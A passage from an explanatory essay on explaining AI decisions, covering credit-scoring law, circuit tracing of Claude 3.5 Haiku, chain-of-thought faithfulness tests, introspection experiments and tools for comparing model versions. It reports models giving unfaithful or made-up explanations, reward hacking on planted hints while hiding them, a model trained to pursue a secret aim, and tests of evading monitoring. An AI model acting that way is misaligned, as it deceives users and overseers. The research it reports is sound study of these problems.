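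In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, said in a circular that the rules apply fully to complex algorithms. A lender that can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal can't use its model's opacity as an excuse. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. Whether or not this circular still stands, the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circular only interpreted.

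### Does the law demand too much?

The Court of Justice requires an explanation that describes the actual procedure accurately and is short enough for a layperson to follow. For a large neural network, these requirements conflict. A complete description of the calculation would be useless to the applicant, and a short list of factors from LIME or SHAP could misrepresent the model. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, question whether the ruling makes scoring more transparent. If Bordt and colleagues are right that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, a bank can't disclose one even when a court orders it to.

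On a more modest reading, the Court asked for something that developers can often provide. They can list the personal data that went into the decision, describe in general terms how the tool uses them, and run the saved version with a few changes to show what would have altered the result. These statements can be true even if nobody understands the weights, though they don't explain why the model treats debt as it does. They may reveal a wrong figure or show the applicant that a factor she considers unfair changed the outcome, either of which could help her a lot in contesting a refusal.

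The usual reply is that a firm that can't provide even this much should not use the tool. The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse suggests the same, as does the American circular. This argument is strong for credit, because a lender can usually choose a simpler model, and in Krishna and colleagues' tests the simplest model was about as accurate as the neural networks. It is weaker for detecting cancer in scans, where giving up the better tool could lead to deaths.

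The threat of a ban could also encourage firms to invent plausible explanations, which most applicants can't check. The rule therefore needs an authority that can run the version that made the decision and compare its behaviour with the firm's explanation. A developer who releases new versions too quickly to save them makes this check impossible, but can slow down the releases or stop using the tool for decisions that people are entitled to contest.

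## Language models examined from inside and asked to explain themselves

Rerunning a saved version of a model shows which inputs change its output, but not how the model turns inputs into output. A language model's developer can also record every number the model computes, or ask the model for its reasons. Researchers at Anthropic did both with a primary-school arithmetic problem.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. They found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

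When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They also traced how it produced the 95 in this longer conversation, and found the same parts at work as before. The model had described a valid way to add 36 and 59, but had used a different one. Nothing in the training forces a model's explanation of arithmetic to match how it does arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

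### How to trace a calculation

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part, called attention, moves information between words, and another, the multilayer perceptron, processes the information at each word separately. Reading the perceptron's neurons directly doesn't help much, because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by building a more readable stand-in for the model:

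1. They train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs from a large stock of "features". The training penalises errors and also penalises using many features at once, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. They run the model on one prompt and record the active features. The software adds a correction wherever the features miss part of the real output, and copies the attention patterns from the original model. On this prompt, the stand-in now gives exactly the same output as the original.
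3. The software calculates how strongly each active feature directly influences each later one. The result is a network of influences called an attribution graph.
4. It removes the features and connections that matter least to the output. Usually, this cuts the number of features to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. People label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that play a similar part.
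6. They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The influence in step 3 is a product, as in the lender's formula. If feature s has activity a and its connection to feature t has weight w, s contributes a × w to t, and t's total input is the sum of these contributions. A feature with activity 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, and one with activity 2 and weight −0.25 contributes −0.5. If a correction from step 2 contributes another 4, the total is 5, and the graph leaves 80% of it unexplained.

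Like SHAP, this procedure divides credit, but among the steps inside the model instead of among the inputs. Its great advantage is the final step, in which researchers suppress features and see how the answer changes. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, while the tens digit stayed the same. This would be expected if the model used two separate calculations. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave a less tidy result, since by the same logic the answer should have been 92, but it was 91.

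### How much a trace explains

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a decision more like the ones people contest. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances. The trace showed that features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that did not appear in the prompt, led to this answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely answer became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead. A developer can record everything the model computes, repeat the case as often as necessary and change one step at a time, which nobody can do with a doctor's brain.

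That is the strongest argument for optimism about explaining these models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research. Anyone can download a tracing program, *circuit-tracer*, from PyPI.

But recording everything is much easier than understanding it. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

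Some of the gaps are systematic. The stand-in copies the model's attention patterns, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it chose option B because B carried a "correct answer" signal, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. An explanation of how a language model read a loan file and picked "approve" or "refuse" from a list could have the same gap.

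The stand-in is also inexact. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22%, where 0% is perfect. On a malware request written in scrambled spelling, the corrections made up almost all of the graph, so nobody could trace why the model had refused. Even when the transcoder gives the right output, it may use different steps from the model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects, which were reasonably similar one layer later but grew less similar with each layer after that.

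The labels depend on human judgment. Even in arithmetic, where anyone can check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers at first labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9". They doubt they would do better with dozens of subtly different features for refusing a request. A developer who tells an applicant that the "unstable income" feature caused their rejection would be relying on such a label.

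### Written reasoning as an explanation

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so a developer could save that reasoning with each decision and hand it over on request. This could replace examining the model from inside only if the written reasoning is faithful, and a trace of the model's internal computation can sometimes show that it isn't. In one test, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's written calculation changed to match.

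Tracing thousands of answers like this is impractical, so researchers usually test faithfulness from outside by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer switches to C, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

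responses that acknowledge the hint / responses that the hint changed

The best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average, so a detailed explanation is no more trustworthy than a brief one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports another of their results, which matters more for tools like Composer. When reinforcement learning trained a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time, so reading its reasoning would have been a poor way to catch the reward hacking.

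Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The results also depended heavily on the marking method. In one method, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and passed doubtful cases to a panel of three other models.

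| Type of hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models were more open about the professor than about anything else by one standard, but by the other they failed to acknowledge the professor's influence nearly half the time. Much of the gap must come from reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as reached independently. A bank's written reasons could similarly mention an applicant's postcode but present the decision as independent of it. The test is also imperfect because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance, in which case there is no influence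 to acknowledge.

The customer may never see the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most things. Either way, a firm that stores only the final answers discards the more informative part of the output.

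Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue just as confidently that it is shorter when the question is reversed. In the study, reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

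A model's reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful to a supervisor who only wants to know whether the model is misbehaving. Researchers call this weaker property monitorability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in the model's documentation a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. Still, a developer who has shown that one version's reasoning is easy to monitor can't assume the same of its successor.

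### Can a model look inside itself?

Haiku's story about carrying the 1 was wrong, but this doesn't prove that models have no access at all to their own workings. To test for such access, a researcher has to know what is going on inside the model and compare it with the model's report. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by putting something there. He recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. This gave a pattern v that represents bread. He then added the pattern to the model's activity h during an unrelated conversation:

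h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model gave it before writing anything from which it could have guessed the word.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. With no injection, none of Anthropic's public models reported a thought in 100 trials, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. However, some unreleased variants, trained to refuse fewer requests, gave many false alarms. Success also depended on the question. When Lindsey merely asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

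*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, and neither model reported one when there was none. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and about three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is odd without identifying it, and then guess a common, concrete word.

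Even the detection of injected thoughts is partly a readiness to say yes. At one setting, Qwen also said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these at that setting, so some real detection seems to remain.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is the most troubling for anyone who wants a model's reasons. He made Opus 4.1 appear to have answered "bread" when the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally, the model said it was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activity, it said the word was intentional and made up a reason. So the model seems to consult its earlier internal state to decide whether an answer was its own, but a customer who asked why it said "bread" would have heard the made-up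 reason stated as fact.

### Comparing two versions

A trace or a written explanation covers one version of a model, while update opacity is about why two versions answer the same case differently. A developer could trace the case in both versions, but if each has its own transcoder, their features don't correspond, and someone would have to match millions of them.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both versions at once. Anthropic researchers proposed it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024); "model diffing" is their name for model comparison. The software feeds the same texts to the old and new versions and records their internal activity, x_old and x_new. Each feature i has a single activity f_i but two patterns, d_i,old and d_i,new, which describe what it contributes to each version. Training minimises

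‖x_old − Σ f_i d_i,old‖² + ‖x_new − Σ f_i d_i,new‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i,old‖ + ‖d_i,new‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the features reproduce each version, and the last penalises heavy use of features. Afterwards, the developer compares the sizes of each feature's two patterns. If both are 1.0, the two versions use the feature equally. If they are 0.05 for the old version and 0.95 for the new one, the new version accounts for 95% of the total, and the update may have introduced the feature.

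A feature that appears only in the new version may not represent a new concept, because the penalty used to train the crosscoder can make an old concept look new. If the old version uses a concept only weakly, training may reduce the penalty by shrinking the old version's pattern for it to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues described this error in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), along with a related one in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each version. They compared Google's small model Gemma 2 before and after its training as a chatbot. When they replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, they found more credible new features, including ones for false information, personal questions and different kinds of refusal. A developer using the original method might have told a regulator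 that an update had added a concept that the old version already used.

*Persona Vectors* (2025) takes a narrower approach. Its researchers instructed a model to behave in a certain way, for instance to flatter, and then to do the opposite. The difference between the average internal activity in the two conditions gives a direction v for flattery. After further training, they measured how far the model's average activity had moved in that direction:

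shift = (average of h_new − average of h_old) · v / ‖v‖

In two open models of modest size, this shift was closely related to how much more flattering, malicious or prone to making things up the model had become. Measuring the training data in the same way beforehand also helped predict which data would strengthen these traits. But somebody has to choose each trait in advance, and nobody would have thought to prepare a direction for goblins. OpenAI might have caught the problem with the ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025 if it had used a direction for flattery, but a company that thought of measuring flattery could also have tested for it by reading the answers.

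Attribution graphs give the fullest account of what additional training did to a model. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to cater to supposed biases in the programs that score its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to keep this aim secret. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of the 100 when they gave the model the same text without the conversational format. The model tended to add a rhyme about its own poem, and suppressing the feature and related ones cut the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

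The same features contributed only weakly to the model's use of chocolate, which came mostly from a direct link between recipes in general and the word "chocolate". The training had produced both a general aim and a fixed habit, which nobody could have told apart by reading the answers. An explanation of an update ought to look like this, but these researchers already knew what their colleagues had trained the model to do. A developer whose model has learned something from a few hours of users' reactions has no such knowledge to guide the search.

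### Keeping up with the updates

To study this altered model, Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder with 10 million features. Some updates may not require a new one. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), by Kissane and colleagues, tested a related kind of feature dictionary and found that dictionaries trained on general models usually still worked after those models were trained as chatbots, though this failed for one model. A developer can check by measuring the old dictionary's errors on the new version. A sharp rise means the dictionary is out of date, but even without one, the dictionary may still have missed a small but important change, since it has no entry for a concept that the old version lacked.

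Ameisen and colleagues say that training a transcoder can involve significant cost and effort, which is worthwhile because researchers can then use it to study many prompts. There is time to do this when a model changes every few months. Composer has a new version every five hours, or about 34 a week, so each transcoder or crosscoder would be out of date before anyone finished labelling its features. More computing power could speed up the training, but people also need considerable time to understand the graphs. If an expert needed just two hours for each graph, one person could study two prompts per version, and based on Anthropic's experience, about one prompt in four would yield a satisfying answer.

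Persona vectors take far less computation. Once the directions exist, a developer can run a fixed set of prompts through each new version and use a few multiplications to measure how far the model has shifted along each direction. The developer could do this before each release, alongside the ordinary tests, provided they occasionally check that the old directions still represent the same traits in the new model. This would alert the developer to known dangers but explain very little.

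A sensible compromise is to run these quick checks on every version and use a crosscoder only on, for example, the first and last versions of each week. If the comparison reveals a troubling new feature, the developer can look for it in the version halfway between and keep halving the interval. With 34 versions, this takes about six comparisons, provided the developer has saved every version and the feature appeared at one point and stayed. The search would fail for a gradual change like Composer's excessive questions. Even a successful search would identify only a batch of users' reactions, and the developer would still have to work out what in it caused the new behaviour.
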